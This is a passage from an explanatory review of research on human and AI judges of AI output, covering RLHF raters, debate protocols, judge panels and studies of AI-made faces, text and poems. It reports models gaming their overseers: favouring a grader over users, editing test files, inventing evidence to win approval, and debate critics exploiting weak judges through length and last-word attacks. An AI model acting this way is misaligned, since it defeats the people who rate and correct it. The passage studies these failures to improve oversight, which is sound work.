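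The trend was similar for harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but their choices between users and leadership changed much less. This suggests that training led the model to give the grader more weight, rather than to follow instructions from anyone more closely. In one informal example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

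These experiments used an automatic scorer, so they are not direct evidence about human raters. They also cover a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But if training on human approval had the same effect, raters would see good behaviour from a model that behaved differently when it didn't expect to be rated.

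### Better checks for raters

A second AI can help a rater by writing a critique that points out possible errors in an answer. Wen and colleagues list this among several proposed aids, including splitting a task into smaller parts and generating test cases. They note that a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on such aids doesn't include this kind of test. An aid that catches ordinary errors may work less well on answers from a model that has learned to get past raters. The critic can also be wrong, and a rater who can't check the answer may be unable to check the critique.

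More time should help when raters have something to check. In the reading task, the raters whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the false positive rate still rose by 24 points after training. But they couldn't read the whole passage, so extra time was of limited use to them. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits for their own evaluators, so their results don't show how much more time would have helped.

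Automatic checks can replace some of the rater's work, but weak checks can cause the same problem as weak raters. In the programming task, rewarding programs for passing two simple tests made incorrect programs harder to catch. More tests aren't always enough. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to write programs that pass tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

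Another kind of automatic check looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one that had detected bad programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. It did little better than guessing on the programs from their own trained model.

Developers can also mix in test answers that they already know to be right or wrong. These reveal mistakes that raters share, which measuring the raters' agreement with one another can't do. If raters accept 65 out of 100 wrong test answers, their false positive rate is probably between 56% and 74%, and the developer knows not to trust their approval on that kind of question. A single test before training isn't enough, though. Wen and colleagues checked their evaluators' skills with practice examples, but most of them still made more errors judging the trained model's answers than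 the starting model's. The test items need to include recent answers from the model in training, because its mistakes may become harder to spot as training goes on.

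## Human judges of debates between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving an AI critic an opponent to help people who can't check the critic's objections. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system for winning, and one can win only if the other loses.

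In one example from "AI safety via debate", two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

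A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge too long to work out. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has miscounted. She splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice's total was wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every split, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number, but if her total was right, he has no error to follow and loses.

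Irving and colleagues describe the benefit of debate in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can only check finished answers can supervise problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect players debated, the same judge could supervise any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes the judge always correctly answers the small question the debate ends on.

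Debate with human judges relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. The judge in their first experiment was a computer program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. However, lying was harder here than it usually is, because the lying debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

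### Questions on which the judge is usually wrong

The lies that worked in that experiment were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. When the program was shown random pixels instead, its errors were spread more evenly over the digits, so the liar had found the program's weak spots.

Whether training rewards honesty depends on how often the honest side wins. Suppose debaters may argue for either answer, and two debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. If the truth beats the falsehood in 60% of debates, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of the time by being honest and 40% by lying. Against a liar, it wins 60% of the time by being honest and 50% by lying. In both cases, honesty raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. But if the truth wins only 40% of debates on some class of question, lying raises that chance by ten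 points against either opponent, and training will push both debaters towards the false answer.

The truth can win most debates overall and still lose most debates on one class of questions. If it wins 80% of debates on nine-tenths of the questions and 40% on the rest, it wins 76% overall. A developer might be pleased with that figure, but training would still favour lying on a tenth of the questions.

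Debaters can also influence which questions the judge answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discusses this problem. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet. But a long debate comes down to a few small questions that the debaters have chosen, and a debater who gains from the judge's mistakes will steer towards that 1%. The error rate on ordinary questions is then a poor guide to the error rate in debates. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the institute, makes the same argument about judges' blind spots in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*

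UK AISI suggests a stricter rule for debates. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1%, as if the judge had got them wrong. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they were. Readers of the proposal raised two good objections. The first is that it isn't clear how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. The second objection is that everything relevant to a particular dispute might fit inside Bob's 1%, which would let him block an honest argument too.

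### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Early experiments used people as debaters. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Most of the questions came from a book of simple but counterintuitive physics problems. This work drew attention to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so complicated that an honest debater can't find the mistake. If such arguments are common, a debater's failure to refute a claim is not good evidence that the claim is true.

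To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge, and they need to know the right answers themselves. Many researchers do this by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue about a question on it, while the judge sees only the debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these experiments, Julian Michael explains that debaters can support their claims with certified quotes, so the judge knows the words are in the story.

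In the first experiments with questions about such texts, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges debates of one or two turns and found no significant gain in accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then tried freer debates between people, in which debaters quoted the hidden text and judges could ask questions. Judges did better than with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This supports the central assumption, because persuasive skill must have helped the honest side more than the other.

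But the certified quotes help the honest debater, who can often point to the sentence in the story that proves the answer, while the opponent can't fake one. An AI that understands a scientific question better than its judge may have no evidence that is as easy to present. In experiments where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

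### Judges who start out mistaken

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The paper, accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers 507 human judges and ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges' only disadvantage was that they knew less about the topics than the model did.

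For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general claim and a false one, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft and that they haven't managed to. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research into such flights and decided they weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the false statement.

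The experiment included roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs, so the judges' average accuracy was only 48.5% at the start. This balance also let the researchers see whether debate talks people out of true beliefs as well as false ones.

Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and then chose again. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words, without seeing the other's turn for that round. In consultancy, one copy of Claude argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could ask it questions.

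| What judges did between their two answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

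Only the change in the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it probably overstates the effect of debate. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after, and 53 isn't reliably better than guessing. This group also happened to start lower than the others. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, about 46 would have been right, so accuracy could have risen by several points without anyone learning anything.

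Some judges went on to discuss the debate with other people, but they had done the same task as the other group up to that point, so their earlier answers are a useful check. Across both groups, about 220 judges in total, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. So many judges would rarely score that high by guessing. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but people still got about four questions in ten wrong. These figures are averages over ten topics, so the false side may still usually win on some topics.

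The result for consultancy is what one would expect if judges can't tell a good case from a bad one. A judge who believed everything the consultant wrote would be right whenever it argued for the truth, which is half the time. Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate, when judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. This differs from the studies of AI faces, where judges' confidence often didn't reflect their accuracy.

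Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already tested debate on people with stronger opinions. Their judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and assessed claims drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate again helped more than consultancy. The gains were smaller than those Carro and colleagues found, but the judges were more accurate to begin with and so had less room to improve. They had probably also thought much more about the pandemic than most people have about topics such as exascale computing.

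### AI judges of the same debates

Developers would like AI models to do some of the judging, since human time is expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the debates to several models, most of them older or smaller than the debater:

| AI judge | Right before | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
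| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The larger models had probably been trained on most of these facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon correct answers. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, the AI judge had never seen the text and relied on the debaters for its contents.

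The researchers also tried to make the AI judges more like the human ones by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view, but to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept answering from a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

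Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that on problems in code, logic and maths, debate improved on consultancy only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability. This may explain some of the differences. A judge below that level presumably can't follow the argument well enough to benefit, which would fit Gemma's poor result.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

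People can follow most arguments about everyday matters, but they may still be swayed by how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence as they liked but couldn't invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick: returning to an early piece of information, making the arguments longer, using professional-sounding jargon, or committing a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma. Each of the 369 judges read a single debate and could earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

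The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Added length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so length may not have been the whole cause. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself.

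A shift of 8.6 percentage points could be enough to make the dishonest side win most debates on some class of questions. If the honest side would normally win 55% of the time, a dishonest opponent who used such a trick would reduce that to about 46%. But the honest side can use the trick too, and if it works equally well for both, the honest side will still win more often. Training would then fill debates with jargon and padding without necessarily making the verdicts worse. The danger is greater if some tricks work better for falsehoods, and this experiment was too small to show whether any do.

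The study's design probably put judges at a disadvantage. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had moved none of them the other way. They chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. They also told the debaters to use the tricks, so the result doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training.

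Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was fixed for each story, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could exist only because two of the mysteries were harder. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second. If order does matter, an easy remedy is to have the debaters write at the same time, as the same group did in its 2026 experiment.

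The 88 judges who could say afterwards which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. Directing judges' attention to such evidence may help, but no judge in this study received that advice, and those who focused on it unprompted may have been better at the task anyway.

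### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but Carro, Liu and their colleagues did not use the verdicts to train their debaters. Two other studies from 2026 did train debaters to win. Both used a weaker AI model as the judge, because training needs more verdicts than people can easily supply. In both studies, a single model learned the two debate roles, solving a maths problem and criticising the solution.

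In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that solutions improved during training and, when the judge was weak, improved more than with a consultancy-style reward. But the critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed that a solution looked correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

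Here it was easier to attack a true answer than to defend it. Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising criticism that the solver can show to be baseless. Their main results come from a single set of training runs, and they say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

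Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using harder problems and more capable models from Google DeepMind. They first trained a model to win an AI judge's approval without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the model's answers both stayed about as accurate as before. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with training on the known right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

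This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticism. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

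Human judges have different weaknesses from these models, so neither study shows what would happen if people gave the verdicts. But people also tend to trust longer explanations, so a critic trained against human judges might well learn to write longer ones too.

### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single verdict. But as with raters, a vote makes matters worse when each judge is more likely than not to be wrong about the question at hand. If three judges are each right 40% of the time and make up their minds independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 28.8%. The majority is therefore right about 35% of the time, which is worse than one judge alone. Larger panels exaggerate the effect:

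| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | More than 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 15% |

The judges in the last row can make the same error without copying one another, just as lay judges of online profiles used the same rules without having met.

A panel of judges can do worse than a single judge even when judges are right more than half the time on average. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, which averages 60%. A panel of 25 would be right on almost all of the first half and 15% of the second, or about 58% overall, rather than the 85% expected from the average. On the second half, the false side would win 85% of debates instead of 60%, which increases the incentive to lie. Voudouris therefore recommends juries only as a partial remedy, which helps when jurors'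 errors are relatively uncorrelated and can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

Carro and colleagues tested panels by combining the answers of people who had each read a debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

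Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. The same kind of judges had already reached about 61% individually. If they had all been equally likely to be right on every question, a majority vote of three should have reached about 66%. The percentages also imply that there were only 72 panels. If so, weighting by confidence changed the final score by only two panels.

In theory, weighting can do much more. If judges decide independently and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for a judge's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge who is right 75% of the time gets a weight of about 1.1, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. A judge who guesses gets zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. But *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022), a study of weighted voting inspired by academic peer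 review, calls it highly unrealistic to assume that anyone knows each judge's ability exactly. Confidence is a rough substitute, but it can't produce a negative weight, so it wouldn't correct the verdict of a panel whose members were all confidently wrong.

Discussion didn't help the human panels. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked over the debate for three to ten minutes and 62.2% after. Among people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise too small to be reliable.

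Discussion can do harm in panels of AI judges. In some panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, with some copies instructed to hold the true general belief and others the false one. Outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases in panels of three, while outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The mistaken judges may have had more persuasive arguments, or may just have followed their instructions more stubbornly. In one comparison of three-judge panels, the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

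The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each judge in the mixed panels also had an invented age, background and other traits, so the benefit may have come from the variety of models, of characters, or both.

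## What misled the judges, and when they were not misled

People who read AI debates chose the true statement more than half the time, but judges in the Turing test picked the chatbot over the person nearly three times out of four. The table compares these and the other main cases.

| Case | Question | AI | Genuine article | Likely misleading cue | AI chosen or trained for its effect on judges | Ground truth |
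|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with persona, Jones and Bergen | Which is human? | 73% | 27% | Casual style | Yes | Yes |
| White faces, Miller and colleagues | Is it real? | 66% | 51% | Good proportions | No | Yes |
| Selected profiles, Jakesch and colleagues | Is it human? | 66% | 52% | Contractions, family words | Yes | Yes |
| Poems, Porter and Machery | Is it human? | 61% | 55% | Ease of reading | No | Yes |
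| The same poems | How good is it? | 5.3 of 7 | 4.2 of 7 | None needed | No | No |
| Pictures, Chen and colleagues | Is it human? | 42% | 63% | Liking | No | Yes |
| Medical replies, Ayers and colleagues | Which is better? | 79% | 21% | Perhaps length and warmth | No | No |
| Programming answers, Kabir and colleagues | Which is better? | 35% | 65% | Thorough, polite style | No | Yes |
| Reading answers after RLHF, Wen and colleagues | Is it correct? | 65% of wrong answers accepted | Not compared | Consistent argument, invented evidence | Yes | Yes |
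| Debates, Carro and colleagues | Which is true? | 42% chose the false side | 58% chose the true side | Not identified | No | Yes |

The chatbot's figures come from paired comparisons, which makes them look more extreme than figures for items judged one at a time. On the common scale of d′, the chatbot scores about −0.87, the faces −0.38, the selected profiles −0.36 and the poems −0.15, while the pictures score +0.53. The imitation that judges preferred most strongly was therefore one that researchers had picked for seeming human. But the faces scored about the same as the profiles without being selected this way, so selection can't be the only cause.

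### Four rules of thumb

Judges expect a person to be casual and personal, and a machine to be formal and polite. This stereotype caused most of the mistakes in the Turing test and the profile study. It may affect listeners too. Ivory and colleagues found that people who said they listened for inflection were more likely to call a voice human, but no more likely to be right.

Experienced judges also have stereotypes, but more accurate ones. Russell and colleagues tested five expert readers, one of whom relied heavily on words that AI overuses. This reader caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o and flagged none of the human ones. When the articles came from Claude, which the reader had never used, the reader caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles.

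A different rule is to favour whatever is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the research, people experience it as liking and take it as a sign that something is familiar or true. Typical faces, which resemble many others, and rhyming poems with a plain meaning should both benefit because they are easy to process. Lavan and colleagues describe a similar proposal for speech, that a voice sounds more natural the closer it is to a prototypical human voice. This might help explain why cloned voices had no advantage over real ones. Ivory and colleagues' listeners rated the clones and the real voices as almost equally distinctive (3.22 and 3.21 out of 5), so the clones weren't noticeably more typical.

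People also use their feelings as evidence. In research that Chen and colleagues cite, a good mood made people more satisfied with their lives, unless someone pointed out what had caused the mood. Similarly, someone moved by a picture may conclude that a person with feelings made it. For the poems, this effect is hard to separate from fluency, since being easy to read might make a poem seem human directly or only by making it more enjoyable. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since judges of faces treated attractiveness as a sign of AI.

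Judges deciding whether an answer is correct tend to trust answers that are long, orderly and confident in tone. Fluency probably contributes, because a clear explanation is easy to follow whether or not it is right. The effect of length varies, though. It made people trust the answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, and it made profiles seem human. But in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), 187 people judged who wrote a set of online texts, and they recognised the longer AI texts as AI more often than the shorter ones.

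### The lean towards "real"

Truth-Default Theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, describes a more general habit of taking things as authentic until there is a reason for suspicion.

Several results suggest that judges lean towards answering "real". Chein and colleagues' judges were right about 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI ones. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, the response bias measure c was −0.24 for faces and −0.07 for voices, and negative values indicate a lean towards "real". Those judges knew that some items were fake, which ought to have made them suspicious, and Ivory and colleagues suspect that the lean is stronger in ordinary life. In a study by Kober and colleagues with only 21 participants, included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified the partner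 correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

A truth default can explain why people accept so many imitations, but not why they would prefer them, because it changes the judges' bias toward accepting (c) and not their ability to tell imitations from the genuine article (d′). In the Turing test, where the judge has to reject one of two witnesses, the default favors neither.

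Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *Is this real?* (2026), by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, reports that people judging deepfake images showed a truth bias, and equates this bias with AI hyperrealism. Hyperrealism would also require a negative d′.

### Three ways to overtake the original

Judges can prefer an imitation to the genuine article without anyone intending it, if the generator favours typical features and judges reward them. The white StyleGAN2 faces are the best candidate for an example of this, since nobody adjusted them to suit human judges. ChatGPT's poems may be another, since a model that favours common phrasing will tend to write verse that is easy to read.

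Alternatively, someone who knows what judges look for can design the imitation around it. The persona in the Turing test is an example. The designer needn't be human, since ChatGPT wrote its own persona in the Finnish version of the game. Hatch and colleagues' prompt for relationship advice is another example, because it listed the qualities that readers would rate.

The remaining method is to optimise against judges' verdicts, which requires no theory of why judges choose as they do. Jakesch and colleagues did this by using a classifier to select profiles. RLHF goes further by changing the model itself, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

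These methods overlap in practice. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models, which is optimisation on a small scale. ChatGPT had been through RLHF before it wrote the poems and medical replies, so some of its appeal may come from training on raters' approval rather than from typicality. Jakesch and colleagues also cite work by Ippolito and colleagues suggesting that developers had tuned language models' word choice to fool people, and that this introduced statistical oddities that software easily detects.

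The evidence is much stronger for design and optimisation than for typicality, because the experiments on the first two included a comparison that isolates the cause. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, and judges called the unselected AI profiles human almost exactly as often as the real ones. The face studies had no such comparison, and Ivory and Nightingale found no significant effect of averageness.

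### How common the effect is

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Mark Louie Ramos, Pennsylvania State University, April 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human work. Four studies had two results each, making 34 in all. Eight results were reliably above 50%, one was reliably below, and the other 25 were consistent with guessing.

| Content | Results | Reliably above 50% |
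|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

If every judge in every study had been guessing, about one of the 34 results should have fallen reliably below 50% by luck, and about one reliably above. The single result below chance is therefore no evidence of a general preference for imitations, while the eight above chance are far more than luck would produce. The result below chance came from a study of social media accounts, and that study describes its participants as performing at essentially chance levels.

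Many of the 25 results "at chance" come from very few people, so they need more care. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many items each of them saw. By that method, a score has to differ from 50% by more than 98/√n percentage points to count as different from chance, where n is the number of judges. That is about 22 points with 20 judges. With two judges, no score can differ by enough, so two people who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy count as compatible with guessing.

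The method can also hide a preference for imitations. Miller and colleagues' 124 judges were right about 42.6% of the time, but the margin for that many judges is 8.8 points, so this well-known demonstration of hyperrealism would also have landed in the chance group. It came out in 2023, too early for the review. In another study, 20 language instructors judged translations from English into Arabic and recognised the machine's 28% of the time. The original researcher called this significantly below guessing, but Ramos doesn't list it as such. Even if it was, it would show a preference for the machine translations only if the instructors labelled the human ones as AI more often.

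Ramos searched one database and screened only the first 1,200 of its 22,541 hits. Two other reviews covered earlier work more broadly. *As good as chance* pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. It also gives people a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. If that figure covers only the fake items, a tendency to answer "real" would explain it without any preference for fakes, and the two numbers together would mean that people still accepted real items more often than fake ones.

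Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 51 experiments on faces alone and found 56.1% accuracy, reliably above chance. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake faces, that means people called the real ones real about 12 percentage points more often than the fakes, so hyperrealism is the exception even for faces.

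However, average accuracy can hide important exceptions. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), Högemann, Betke and Thomas cite a study of 50,444 people who were right about 75% of the time on pictures from several popular generators. According to Ramos, the three researchers' own 104 participants caught 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Someone who wants to deceive people will use the generator that works, so the people who see its pictures will be fooled more often than the average suggests.

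### Where judges were not misled

Judges usually did better when nobody had tailored the AI's output to them. They beat chance against the diffusion faces, the pictures in the Astral Codex Ten test, and GPT-4.5 without its persona. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* gives another example, in which judges read excerpts from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, and from versions written by several language models. They called 64% of the long real excerpts human, compared with 16% to 48% of the models'.

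The result was different for opening lines, where judges called only 29% of the real ones human, and 47% of those from one version of GPT-4. There were only 49 and 30 judgements respectively, so the difference could be chance, but strangers greeting each other on the telephone could plausibly sound stilted. More text then gave the judges other evidence to use. In another study, though, readers of Turing test transcripts did worse on longer ones.

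Comparing two items directly may help too. Chein and colleagues' participants were right 57% of the time about single texts and 78% of the time when they saw a human and an AI comment side by side. The layout may not explain the whole difference, since the comments were different material from the texts, and judges in the Turing test also had both conversations in front of them. Familiar subjects helped somewhat. The same participants were right 60% of the time about texts of general interest and 54% of the time about science texts.

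The judges who did best on questions of truth had something to check. Kabir and colleagues' programmers could run the code, and they preferred the human answers. Readers of a debate could see each side's objections to the other, while people who questioned a single consultant had to find the objections themselves. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could also run programs, but that helped less once the AI had learned to get past their tests.

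Not every case fits. Nobody selected ChatGPT's poems for seeming human, and readers still misjudged them.

### Rival explanations

The human work may have been poor. This is a serious objection to comparisons of quality, such as those between a chatbot and unpaid doctors on Reddit. It also applies to the Arabic translations, because the human translators were students. In three of the studies that Ramos reviewed, assessors who had trouble telling AI-written application essays or manuscripts from human ones often thought the AI's were better, and they may well have been right. Bored witnesses could also account for part of GPT-4.5's lead. But lack of effort can't explain the results for photographs of faces, and the human poets included Shakespeare and Dickinson, although readers saw some of their lesser-known poems.

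Preselection fully explains the profile results and much of the Turing test result. This defeats the idea that ordinary AI output seems more human than people do. But it doesn't make the effect unreal, since fraudsters can also select their output and developers routinely train models on human approval. Selection is a weaker explanation for the faces, since the non-white faces went through the same screening and gained no advantage.

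Inexperience makes judges easier to mislead. Five experienced readers almost never misjudged articles that fooled other people half the time, and super-recognisers judged faces better than ordinary people did. But inexperience alone would lead judges to guess at random rather than share mistakes, and experience corrects shared mistakes only if judges learn the right answers. In the Turing test, frequent chatbot users did no better than anyone else. Ayers and colleagues' five judges were not novices either, since all were health professionals.

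Journals and reporters may also favour surprising results. A finding that people prefer fake faces gets more attention than a finding that they can usually spot them, so readers will hear of the effect more often than it occurs. The many published results at chance are only partly reassuring, because "people can't tell" is a striking headline too. Preregistration and replication are better safeguards. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses beforehand and found the same preference for GPT-4.5 in two groups of people, though GPT-5's lead in the longer games was slight. Gray and colleagues found hyperrealism again with a newer face generator. The preference for AI poems has the weakest support of this kind. It was small and came from one model's imitations of ten poets, and later poetry tests have mostly found judges close to chance.
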